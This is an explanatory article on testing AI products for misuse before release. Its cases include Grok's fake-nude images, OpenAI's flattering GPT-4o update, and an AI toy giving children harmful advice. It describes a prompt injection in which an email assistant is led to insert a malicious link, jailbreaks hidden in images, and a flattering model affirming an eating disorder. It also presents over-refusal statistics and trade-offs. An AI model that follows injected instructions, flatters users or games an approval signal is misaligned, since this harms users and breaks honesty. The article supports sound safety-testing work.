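# Testing AI products for misuse before release

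## What pre-release misuse testing is

Pre-release misuse testing is what an AI developer does before releasing a product to find out how people could harm others or themselves by using it in ways other than the advertised one. It is separate from the more familiar testing of whether the product works as promised. Some users, such as fraudsters, intend harm, while others are harmed when they use the product in good faith for a purpose its makers never had in mind.

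Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's companies offer on the social network X and as a separate app, includes a tool that makes and edits pictures. A tester can check whether the tool does its job by uploading a photograph, asking for a different background and looking at the result. A second question is what else someone could do with it. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (Rankin, 2026) reported from a lawsuit by the state of Virginia that the tool reached all Grok users in December 2025. Within weeks, users were making realistic fake images of real people undressed. On 12 January 2026 Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation, citing reports of such images and of sexualised images of children (Ofcom, 2026). The investigation covers, among other things, whether X updated its risk assessment before making a significant change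 to the service, which is a legal version of the second question. By October Ofcom had moved on to deciding whether X had met its duties, according to *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026).

Grok's tool did not malfunction here. Judged only as image editing, a convincing fake nude is good work, and any gain in realism that pleases honest customers also makes the fakes more convincing. Even thorough checks of picture quality would not have exposed the problem. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) separates the general question of whether a system works for people's interests from the question of whether it could work against them. The two questions need different evidence, since you can't infer much about the worst result from a good average.

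### Terms

A product's *advertised function* is what its developer says it is for, such as making and editing images in the case of Grok's tool. *Function testing* checks that the product performs this function as claimed. *Misuse* is deliberate use of the product to cause harm, such as editing a colleague's holiday photo to make her appear undressed and humiliate her.

People can disagree about where the advertised function stops and misuse begins. Virginia's attorney general alleges, as Rankin reported, that the Musk companies removed standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity. SpaceXSI, the AI subsidiary of Musk's SpaceX, replies that "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool and that it promptly tightened its protections. Misuse testing would have told the companies little if Virginia is right, but if SpaceXSI is right, testers could have looked for those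 ways before release. People were already using Grok this way in May 2025, seven months before the tool reached everyone, when it answered requests on X such as "take off her clothes" with sexually explicit images (Michigan Public, 2026).

*Unintended use* is use in good faith for a purpose the developer neither designed nor tested the product for. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the safety checks that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and that no release check tracked flattery. People had also begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus for the company. *Misuse testing*, despite its name, has to cover sincere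 users as well as malicious ones, because tests designed only to catch attackers will miss the danger to someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a marriage.

A *scenario* is a written account of who would use the product, for what harmful purpose, by what steps and with what result. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) gives an example from work at Microsoft, involving an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends the user a message containing hidden instructions. The assistant follows them, because language models often fail to distinguish their operator's instructions from the text they are processing, and puts a malicious link in its summary. The user clicks the link and loses data or installs malware. A scenario is narrower than a *threat model*, the stated assumptions about which actors, goals, resources and routes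 to harm the testing must cover.

A *safeguard* is any measure that makes misuse harder. For example, Campaign Asia's *X removes Grok undressing feature following backlash* reports that X responded to the outcry by blocking the editing of real people into revealing clothing, limiting image-making through the Grok account to paying subscribers, and planning a geographical block for countries where such edits are illegal. Safeguards need testing too, because they can fail. The News International cited a Reuters finding that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said that the people shown had not consented.

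A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a model that accepts text and images. The model usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but often complied when the request was inside an image.

In *red teaming*, people or programs act as adversaries and look for ways to make the product cause harm. For example, Microsoft's red team played a scammer and connected a language model to ordinary speech software to test whether the combination could talk a victim into a scam. Developers also test for misuse in other ways, such as running fixed sets of harmful requests and counting the refusals. The term "red teaming" is used loosely and can include testing without an adversary, as when Microsoft's red team plays ordinary users who run into failures by accident.

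### The model and the product

A *model* is the trained program that turns an input into an output. A *product*, which the technical literature usually calls a "system", is one or more models plus everything the developer puts around them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, content processing, web access and links to other applications.

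Much of what surrounds the model in a product affects how it can be misused. The system prompt gives the model standing instructions that steer it in every conversation. When a version of GPT-4o proved too flattering, OpenAI first changed the system prompt, then began fully restoring the older version, which took about a day. Tools let the model act, for instance by reading a mailbox or running code. Filters block harmful inputs or outputs. Accounts let the developer restrict a feature by age or payment and block people who abuse it.

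A model that is safe in one product can be unsafe in another, so each product needs its own testing, however well the model has been tested. The Singapore company FoloToy built Kumma, a talking teddy bear, on OpenAI's GPT-4o (The New York Times, *FoloToy AI toy bear 'Kumma' speaks of sex, knives and pills*). In November 2025 the US consumer group PIRG found that the bear explained how to find and light matches and, when researchers prompted it, talked at length about sex (OPB, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn*, 2025). Instructions for striking a match are harmless when ChatGPT gives them to an adult but dangerous when a toy gives them to a small child, even if the model is the same. OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, and FoloToy suspended sales and began a safety review (OECD incident record, *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions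 to Children*, 2025). By then the bear had already been on sale for $99.

Products for adults differ in the same way. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare one model in two jobs, helping with creative writing and summarising patient records, and a mistake with patient records can do far more damage. Their email scenario can arise only in a product, because a bare model has no mailbox for a scammer to write to. A safeguard may also cover one product and not another. X's first restrictions on Grok applied inside X but not in the standalone app, Campaign Asia reported. As a result, an attack that works on the bare model may fail against the finished product, and testers who look only at the model will miss weak filters and badly protected databases.

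### From training to launch

The developer first trains the model. It collects and cleans data, then spends weeks or months on pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from enormous quantities of text, images or sound. Post-training then adjusts the model's behaviour, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. Choices made during training already affect misuse. Bengio and colleagues note, for example, that developers can remove examples containing dangerous knowledge from the data.

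Capability tests come next. In May 2025, OpenAI listed the ones it uses: question sets on mathematics, coding and chat, and long sessions in which experienced staff talk to the model. For potentially frontier models, the company also checks whether a release could enable severe harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. The results help testers decide what to test later, since a small model may know too little about weapons to need testing for that risk.

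Next, the developer adds safeguards by training the model to refuse harmful requests and by building filters and account rules into the product. In misuse testing, people then look for ways past these safeguards. Much of this testing requires a nearly finished product, so it happens late in the schedule, when a fixed launch date limits the time available.

The people who find a flaw may not be the ones who fix it. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and product teams develop the fixes. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how testers found a category of wording that got past the image generator DALL-E's defences against sexually explicit pictures, and how OpenAI strengthened those defences before deploying the system. Each fix requires another round of testing to check whether it works and whether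 it has broken something else.

Someone then has to decide whether to release the product. Before the April 2025 update, OpenAI had good scores and favourable reactions from a small group of users who had tried the new version, but a few expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update and later called this the wrong decision. It has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when the numbers look good.

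After launch, the developer monitors the product in use. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on a Friday. By Sunday, it knew from real use that the update had a problem the pre-release checks had missed, and it started the rollback on Monday.

In practice the stages overlap, and developers alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, blur the stages further. A companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that testing before deployment is by itself a poor guide to what agents will do in use.

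### Where outside testers come in

Developers can admit outside testers at several points on this path. They do so partly for expertise that their own staff lack, and partly because independent testers have less of a stake in the answer. What the testers can learn depends on the version they get, as Ahmad and colleagues set out:

| Version | What testers can learn | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch, no safeguards | What the model can do at an early stage, without refusals in the way | Harder to use, and unlike the version that the public will get |
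| Before launch, some safeguards | Whether trained refusals hold | Still not the protection that the final product will have |
| Before launch, safeguards in model and product | Whether some of the product's own defences, such as filters, hold as well | May lack the policy enforcement and detection of the live service |
| After launch | How the complete product stands up | The public already has it |

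Testers with early access can find behavior the developer didn't expect. Testers of GPT-4o's speech features found that the model sometimes imitated the user's own voice without being asked. PIRG's researchers, by contrast, examined a toy that was already on the market, so their findings could protect only later buyers.

### The origin of red teaming

Red teaming is much older than AI. Majumdar and colleagues trace it to the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, ran simulations for the American government in which a red team represented the Soviet Union. The practice spread to computer security in the 1980s, when the National Security Agency used red teams to assess the security of classified systems. Within a year of ChatGPT's release in November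 2022, DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

In October 2023, President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) officially defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ...", often done under controlled conditions and with the people who built the system. The definition covers more than misuse, since the flaws it lists include discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), but Majumdar and colleagues used almost the same wording as their working definition later that year.

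While the order was still in force, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues found in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) that its definition was too vague to build rules on. It leaves open which risks to look for, who should take part and with what resources, and how to record the findings. They examined six red-teaming exercises, most of them by AI companies, and found little common practice. Some used experts with few limits on their time. Others used crowds of volunteers or paid workers with limited time, who tended to go for whatever was easiest to break. The public could see specific examples of the harmful behaviour from only three of the six. A developer's statement that it has red-teamed a product therefore means little unless readers know who tested it, which version they tested, and what they were looking for.

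## How testing for misuse differs from testing whether a product works

OpenAI's *Red teaming*, a guide for software developers, recommends scored tests for checking that a system behaves as intended, and red teaming for "adversarial, abusive, or unexpected inputs". Both involve sending requests to the product and grading the responses, but they differ in where the requests come from, how the tester uses the grades, which results count as failures, and when the tester can stop. As a product becomes more capable, it tends to do better on function tests, but misuse testers tend to find worse problems.

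### Averages and worst cases

A function tester wants to know how the product will do with the people it is meant for, so the test requests should resemble theirs. Write *p(x)* for the share of users' requests that are request *x*, and *s(x)* for the score of the product's answer, say 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The tester is after the expected score:

expected score = Σ *p(x)* · *s(x)*, summed over all requests *x*

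Nobody can test a product on every possible request, but its average performance on a random sample is a good estimate of its average performance overall, and the estimate improves as the sample grows. Rare requests barely affect this average.

A misuse tester has no use for *p(x)*, because an adversary chooses what to send. Let *h(x)* be the harm that follows from input *x*, and let *A* be all the inputs that the adversary can reach with the skill, money and access they have. The tester is now after the maximum harm:

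maximum harm = max *h(x)*, over all *x* in *A*

The formula no longer includes how often customers send each input. An input that one honest customer in a million would send counts as much as the most common one, because the adversary can send it every time. Testers try only a small part of *A*, so the worst result they find is a lower bound on the true maximum. The true maximum may be much worse, especially because a model can refuse a request once and grant it on a later attempt.

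Suppose a shop tests a customer-service assistant on 10,000 requests sampled from its records, and the assistant answers 9,950 correctly. It scores 99.5%, with a sampling error of about 0.14 percentage points either way. This is a sound test of whether the assistant works. If next month's customers resemble last month's, about one in 200 will get a wrong answer.

Suppose the assistant can issue refunds, and a certain wording makes it do so without checking the order. Honest customers use that wording by accident once in a million requests. The chance that it appears in the sample is about 1%, and one appearance would change the score by only a hundredth of a percentage point. A fraudster who knows the wording gets a refund every time, so 5,000 automated requests at $200 each would cost the shop $1 million. The 99.5% score would still be accurate, but nobody could have learned about the fraud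 from it.

The shop also can't tell from the score how serious the 50 errors are. They might all be wrong opening times, or 49 might be wrong opening times and one a customer's home address given to a stranger. A grader may even have marked an improper refund as correct because the reply was quick and polite and the customer got what they asked for. Someone will eventually ask whether two of the shop's cleaning products are safe to mix, but that question may not appear in the records.

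### What counts as failure, and when to stop

An answer fails a function test if it falls short of what the developer promised, but in misuse testing a skilful answer is often the failure and a clumsy one may be harmless. Four outside companies looked for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the severity of a jailbreak depended on how much prohibited help it unlocked and then on how much it reduced the model's ability. A jailbreak that leaves the model unable to write a working attack is less serious than one that leaves its skills intact.

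The result of a misuse test also depends on the attacker as much as on the product. OpenAI tested Astra on a fixed set of adversarial requests written by attacker programs that were instructed to jailbreak GPT models. Earlier models did worse than Astra, which OpenAI says was expected because the requests were designed to defeat those models. To check that Astra had learned more than how to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the requests from an attacker program it had not used to produce training data. Tests of whether a product works need less of this care. Astra scores 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, which tests how well models help clinicians, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scores 60.5, so a reader can conclude that Astra is better at this job.

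Someone testing whether a product works can set a pass mark in advance and stop once the sample is large enough to show whether the product meets it. Misuse testing has no such stopping point, because testers who find nothing may have looked in the wrong place. OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make finding them take a lot of time and resources. Its own searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop software attacks, so the company added countermeasures and kept testing. A tester might reasonably stop when finding the next jailbreak would take more resources than any likely adversary would spend, but that requires a good estimate of what the adversary would spend.

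### What greater capability does

In 2021 Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to give a talk on how AI for drug discovery could be misused. Collaborations is a small American company that designs medicines with AI. "The thought had never previously struck us," its scientists and their co-authors wrote in a 2022 article, which Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, reproduces in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. Even the company's earlier projects on Ebola and nerve poisons had not led them to consider it.

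The company's program, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules and scores them. It normally rewards molecules predicted to act on the target of a disease and penalises those predicted to be toxic. For the experiment, the scientists made it reward predicted toxicity too, and steered it towards compounds like the nerve agent VX. In less than six hours, on the company's own server, MegaSyn produced 40,000 molecules that met the scientists' threshold. They included VX and other known chemical weapons, although the training data had contained no such agents. Some of the new molecules were predicted to be more toxic than the known ones.

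A function test of MegaSyn would check, among other things, how well it predicts toxicity, because a drug designer needs to avoid poisons. Any improvement on that test also makes the program better at finding poisons when it is reversed to seek toxicity. The developer can't separate these abilities within the model, and a team that tracked only the program's success at designing drugs would see the improvement but miss the added risk.

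The experiment proved less than some of its publicity implied. Nobody made any of the molecules, so their toxicity remains a prediction. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, treats the toxicity as unproven but concludes that the scientists showed how easily they could redirect such a program, which is a serious enough finding by itself. In *A different shade of grey*, Chris von Csefalvay (2022) called the fear of AI inventing chemical weapons unreasonable and said the world already has enough of them. That is a fair objection to any claim about *uplift*, meaning how much a product improves someone's ability to do harm compared with the tools they already have. A would-be poisoner can already choose from known nerve agents and would still have to make one. The experiment did not measure uplift.

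The scientists also owned MegaSyn and could rewrite its scoring, which a customer using a finished product may be unable to do. Their set *A* was therefore larger than a customer's. But the company had built MegaSyn on open-source software, so restricting access to it would not have stopped a capable outsider from building something similar.

The two kinds of test also differ in how safely their results can be published. A developer can publish a disappointing accuracy score without endangering anyone, but a successful misuse test may produce something dangerous. Spiez Laboratory reviewed the article before the authors submitted it. The authors had already left out details, and the journal's editor and reviewers removed more. Ekins later recommended weighing risks against benefits before starting such work, and asked whether it should be done at all.

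The same pattern appears in computer security, where the evidence is stronger because the testers could check that the results worked. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and ordinary research tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. Astra found several unknown flaws and, after 29 hours, had combined them into a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some protections. It then adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. Both a company trying to secure its browser and a criminal trying to break into it would consider this outstanding performance.

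### When safety and usefulness pull apart

A developer could reduce the maximum harm to almost nothing by making the product refuse everything, but the product would then be useless. Developers therefore also measure *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests. OpenAI's biology tests of Astra cover both harm and over-refusal, using three kinds of request: severe ones, which could help someone make a weapon; dual-use ones, which could serve either medicine or harm; and benign ones. Higher scores are better for all three.

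| Biology requests | What the score measures | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Safe answers | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Dual-use | Safe answers | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| Benign | No needless refusal | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.978 |

Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on safety but lower on helpfulness. OpenAI describes this as a substantially improved safety bar with a slight regression in over-refusals. If the scores are read as shares of requests, unsafe answers to severe requests fell from 5.7% to 0.2%, while needless refusals doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. SecureBio, an outside organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on, using a separate set of biology requests, and found the same trade-off. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, down from 99%.

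Judging whether that is a good trade requires numbers that neither test provides. If 100 of ten million biology requests were severe and the rest benign, then at the rates in OpenAI's table, GPT-5.6 Sol would give about 5.7 unsafe answers and Astra 0.2. Astra would also refuse about 220,000 harmless requests, compared with 110,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The change is worth making if one unsafe answer does more than 20,000 times the harm of one needless refusal, which is easy to believe for help with a pandemic virus but not for most other subjects. The calculation only shows what a developer would need to know, because the ratio of severe to benign requests is invented and test sets may be harder than ordinary traffic.

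The 0.998 is also an average over requests that OpenAI selected, and an adversary would look for the 0.002 that got unsafe answers. It reflects only the model's own refusals, not the separate monitors that can block an answer in the finished product. Developers often report misuse results as averages because the share of safe answers is much easier to compute than the worst case.

Better training can improve safety and helpfulness together. Astra beats GPT-5.5 on all three rows of the table. OpenAI also reports that on challenging conversations drawn from real use, Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and was less likely to refuse harmless ones. Biology is probably harder because honest and dangerous requests can call for the same knowledge. For example, OpenAI's monitors restrict help with troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment, which both a vaccine researcher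 and a terrorist might need.

Developers can ease the conflict by checking who the user is. Security staff often need to prove that a flaw is exploitable before they can decide how urgently to fix it. Under its ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of OpenAI's test tasks that involved writing such proofs. Under Daybreak Blue, a configuration for a limited set of organisations doing authorised defensive work, it completed 92%. Whether writing a piece of code is an intended use or misuse can therefore depend on the customer, which testing the model alone cannot establish. This arrangement shifts part of the risk to the vetting of customers, so OpenAI's threat model includes attackers who take over a trusted account.

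### Sincere users and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI launched a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, then withdrew it within days. No adversary was involved. The company's account of how it made the update helps explain why routine tests missed the problem.

In post-training, OpenAI scores a model's answers using several reward signals. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users sometimes favour answers that agree with them, so training a model on their approval can make it more likely to agree with them.

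The favourable user reactions before launch came from an A/B test, which compares a new version with the current one. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers and patterns of use. The test relied partly on the same measure as the training, so a model that had learned to win approval did well, and the good result was almost certain to be misleading.

OpenAI had no release check for flattery, which is surprising because its Model Spec, the company's published statement of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages flattery. Researchers at the company were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The experts who tried the model by hand had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, though some of them worried more about this version's tone and style.

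*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the update, cites a Bloomberg example in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder described welcoming hunger pangs and dizziness and asked for affirmations to celebrate them. ChatGPT supplied some. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If only one in 100,000 of them had made such a request in earnest, 5,000 people a week would have done so, too few to show in any average.

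Neither formula suits these users well. An average over everyone buries them, and a search for the worst input an adversary could find is aimed at someone else, because a person with an eating disorder isn't trying to defeat a safeguard. It makes more sense to take the average harm within each group of users who could come to harm, and then look at the worst-off group:

worst group harm = max over groups *g* of Σ *p(x | g)* · *h(x)*

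Here *p(x | g)* is how often people in group *g* send request *x*. Someone still has to think of the group first. By September 2026 OpenAI was testing Astra in long simulated conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, and grading every reply, not just the last. This method would have been a much better test of the April 2025 update than thumbs-up ratings.

### What older fields contribute

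Software engineers had a method for thinking about misuse long before chatbots. They often plan a program with *use cases*, short accounts of how a user gets something done, such as "a customer returns a damaged lamp and receives a refund". In 1999 John McDermott and Chris Fox proposed also writing *abuse cases*, in which the interaction ends in harm. Soon afterwards, Guttorm Sindre and Andreas Opdahl developed *misuse cases*, which are similar. They drew these on the same diagram as the use cases, with arrows to show which function each misuse threatens and which countermeasure would reduce it.

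For the shop's assistant, the misuse case corresponding to the lamp example would be "a fraudster receives a refund for a lamp they never bought". The shop might respond by requiring an order number and a photograph of the damage. That leads to another misuse case, in which the fraudster sends a faked photograph, and the process can continue for as long as it seems worthwhile. Designers using this method have to consider how someone could turn each function against its owner, and they can do so before anyone has written code. A misuse case is similar to a scenario, though choosing which scenarios to test is a separate problem.

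The idea of *reasonably foreseeable misuse* comes from product safety. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide to writing international safety standards, applies the term to uses that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. The international standard for machine safety, ISO 12100, gives examples such as lapses of concentration, taking the easiest way to do a task, and pressure to keep a machine running. These are mostly the habits of tired or hurried people, and a warning in the manual does not relieve the manufacturer of responsibility for them.

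The European Union's AI Act, its general law on AI, borrows the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for use outside a system's *intended purpose* that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. *Article 3*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, technical documents, and promotional and sales materials. Sales materials matter in disputes like the one over Grok. If the Musk companies did market a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity, as Virginia alleges, it would be hard to call the nudity misuse under this definition.

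The Act's main duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires providers to evaluate the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Its rules on testing are mostly about whether the system works. Tests must ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose, using thresholds that the provider sets in advance to suit that purpose. The rules address misuse only indirectly, by requiring tests to help the provider choose its measures against risk and show that the system meets the Act's other requirements. *Recital 65*, part of the Act's preamble, says that providers need not give a system extra training to deal with foreseeable misuse, but encourages them to consider it.

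None of these high-risk duties apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act without changing the definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) reports that, under the new timetable, the high-risk rules will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems embedded in other products from 2 August 2028.

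A new ban in the same regulation already applies, and it comes much closer to requiring misuse testing. It took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The ban covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider may not put such a system on the market if producing this material is its purpose, or if the material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A provider will find it hard to know whether an outcome is reproducible without trying to produce it.

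The regulation's preamble also requires providers to take account of foreseeable ways of getting around the safeguards. This goes well beyond the kind of misuse expected from a tired machine operator. Someone who rewords a request to get past a filter is often trying to cause the harm the filter exists to prevent, whereas a worker who props open a safety guard wants to finish the job.

### Products with no fixed function

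All of this assumes that a product has an advertised function and that some uses fall outside it. That is true of the shop's assistant, but less clearly true of ChatGPT. In its first statement on the flattering update, OpenAI said its goal was to help users "explore ideas, make decisions, or envision possibilities", and few requests fall outside that. A critic could say that nothing falls outside the function of an assistant meant for everything, so misuse testing is just function testing with more harmful examples.

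The objection fails for malicious use, because harm can be defined without reference to a product's function. Fraud is harmful whether or not the developer advertised help with writing letters. Majumdar and colleagues recommend that the people planning a system specify both what they want from it and what they "absolutely cannot allow it to do". That second list can be short even when the permitted uses are endless. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes the disruption of industrial control systems and a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. The new EU ban likewise depends on what a system foreseeably produces, regardless of its maker's stated purpose.

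Developers can also set a boundary by forbidding certain uses. CEELM's *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* imagines that Microsoft's usage policy bars customers from using its assistant Copilot to filter job applications. If a customer's staff used it to screen CVs anyway, they would be changing its intended purpose, and the customer might become the legal provider of a high-risk system. Copilot would still be able to rank applicants, though, so a tester who tried only permitted uses would miss what people actually do with the product.

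The objection is stronger for sincere use. OpenAI's stated goal for ChatGPT was to help people make decisions, and whether to leave a marriage is a decision. By that description, the flattering update failed at ChatGPT's advertised function, in a kind of conversation that nobody had tested properly. The practical problem was that neither the safety tests nor the usefulness tests were designed to detect this failure.

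## Why competition gives developers a reason to test for less time

Misuse testing has no natural stopping point, so the developer has to decide when to stop. Another day of testing might uncover a serious problem, but it costs money and delays the launch. A firm that cares only about profit will stop earlier than the public would like, and competition from a rival makes it stop even earlier.

### When one firm should stop

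Suppose each day of testing costs the firm *c*, which covers the testers' pay and the profit lost by launching a day later. The product would cause expected harm *D* if the firm launched it untested. As the firm fixes the problems testers find, the expected harm falls at a constant proportional rate *k*, so after *T* days it is *D* · e^(−*kT*). If *k* is 0.1 per day, the harm halves about once a week. The firm bears only a share *s* of the harm, through losses such as lawsuits and lost customers, and other people bear the rest.

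cost to the firm = *c* · *T* + *s* · *D* · e^(−*kT*)

One more day of testing adds *c* to the first term and takes about *k* · *s* · *D* · e^(−*kT*) off the second. The firm should continue while the saving exceeds the cost, and stop when the two are equal. Solving for *T* gives the best stopping time:

*T*\* = (1/*k*) · ln(*k* · *s* · *D* / *c*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If *k* · *s* · *D* is no larger than *c*, even the first day of testing costs more than it saves, so the firm's best testing time is zero.

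The table uses *k* = 0.1 and *D* = $500 million. All the numbers in this model are illustrative and don't describe any real product.

| Case | Cost of a day (*c*) | Firm's share of harm (*s*) | Best stopping time | Expected harm left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | $2 million | 0.2 | 16 days | $100 million |
| Rivalry makes delay dearer | $5 million | 0.2 | 7 days | $250 million |
| Firm bears all the harm | $2 million | 1 | 32 days | $20 million |

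At a share of 0.2, a firm that lost $10 million per day of delay would not test at all. Because of the logarithm, doubling *c* or halving *s* shortens the best testing time by seven days whenever that time is at least seven days.

If society loses only $2 million from each day's delay, the 32 days in the last row are also best for society. Rivalry doesn't change this, since the extra $3 million is profit that would go to a competitor. But users may also lose something by waiting. Seven days would be best for society only if users gained $23 million from each day of earlier access, on top of what the firm earns. That is conceivable for a program that finds medicines, but hard to believe for a picture editor.

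The weakest assumption is that *k* is constant. Testers may find the easy problems first, in which case later days of testing remove less risk. The firm also has to guess *k*, and it learns little about it from a week without findings.

### Adding a second firm

Now suppose two identical firms are preparing similar products, and each day that one launches ahead of the other moves $3 million of profit from the later firm to the earlier one. A day of testing then costs each firm $5 million, as in the second row above. If they can choose only between 16 days and 7, the cost to a firm in millions of dollars is:

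| | Rival tests for 16 days | Rival tests for 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests for 16 days | 52 | 80 |
| Firm tests for 7 days | 36 | 64 |

Each firm pays less by testing for seven days, whatever its rival does. Both therefore test for seven days and pay $64 million each, when they could have paid $52 million each by both testing for 16 days. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had chosen differently. Neither firm gains a lead, because they launch on the same day.

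Competition doesn't always give a firm a reason to test for less time. If a day's lead were worth less than about $1.3 million, a firm would lose money by cutting its testing from 16 days to 7. The outcome could also change if the firm that releases first gained only $1 million a day, because it had to offer discounts to win customers, while the later firm still lost $3 million. Each firm would then do best by matching the other's testing time, so both could settle on either 16 days or 7, a situation game theorists call a *stag hunt*.

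The outcome of a stag hunt depends on trust. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, set out the general condition in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). A firm should cooperate if it expects to do better that way than by defecting, given how likely it thinks the other firm is to cooperate. In the stag hunt above, a firm should test for 16 days only if it is at least 86% sure that its rival will too. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, no degree of confidence is enough, but firms that face each other repeatedly can reward restraint and retaliate against cheating.

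Askell and colleagues name five things that make cooperation more likely:

- firms trust each other more;
- they gain more by cooperating together;
- a firm that cooperates alone loses less;
- a firm that cheats gains less;
- everyone loses more when all of them cheat.

The argument that competition gives developers a reason to test for less time assumes that releasing first is a large advantage. That may not be true, because later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from how the market received its product.

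Many people in the industry believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a 2026 petition acknowledging that no lab can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The petition is evidence of what insiders think about the pace of AI development in general, but it doesn't show how long companies spend testing for misuse.

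Rivalry is only part of the reason companies test too little, so a company can sincerely want a rule that binds its rivals and itself, yet still lobby against a strict one. In the example, both firms would prefer a common minimum of 16 days to the seven they end up with, and would accept any minimum up to about 29. They would oppose a minimum of 32 days, the best time for society, because most of the benefit of the extra testing goes to other people. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accuses the industry of saying one thing and lobbying for another. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require.

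### Models of AI races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

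If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team settles on the same level:

safety = μ / (*e* · *n*), or 1 if that is greater than 1

With μ = 1 and full enmity (*e* = 1), two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the risk is 80%. If the enmity is halved, two teams take full precautions, but with five teams the risk is still 60%. A larger μ makes the race safer, because skill then matters more in deciding the winner and a team gains less by skimping on safety.

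In this model, a disaster is equally bad for every team and harms no outsiders, yet the teams still cut their precautions. Rivalry alone can therefore lead to too little safety, even among firms that would bear the full harm of a disaster.

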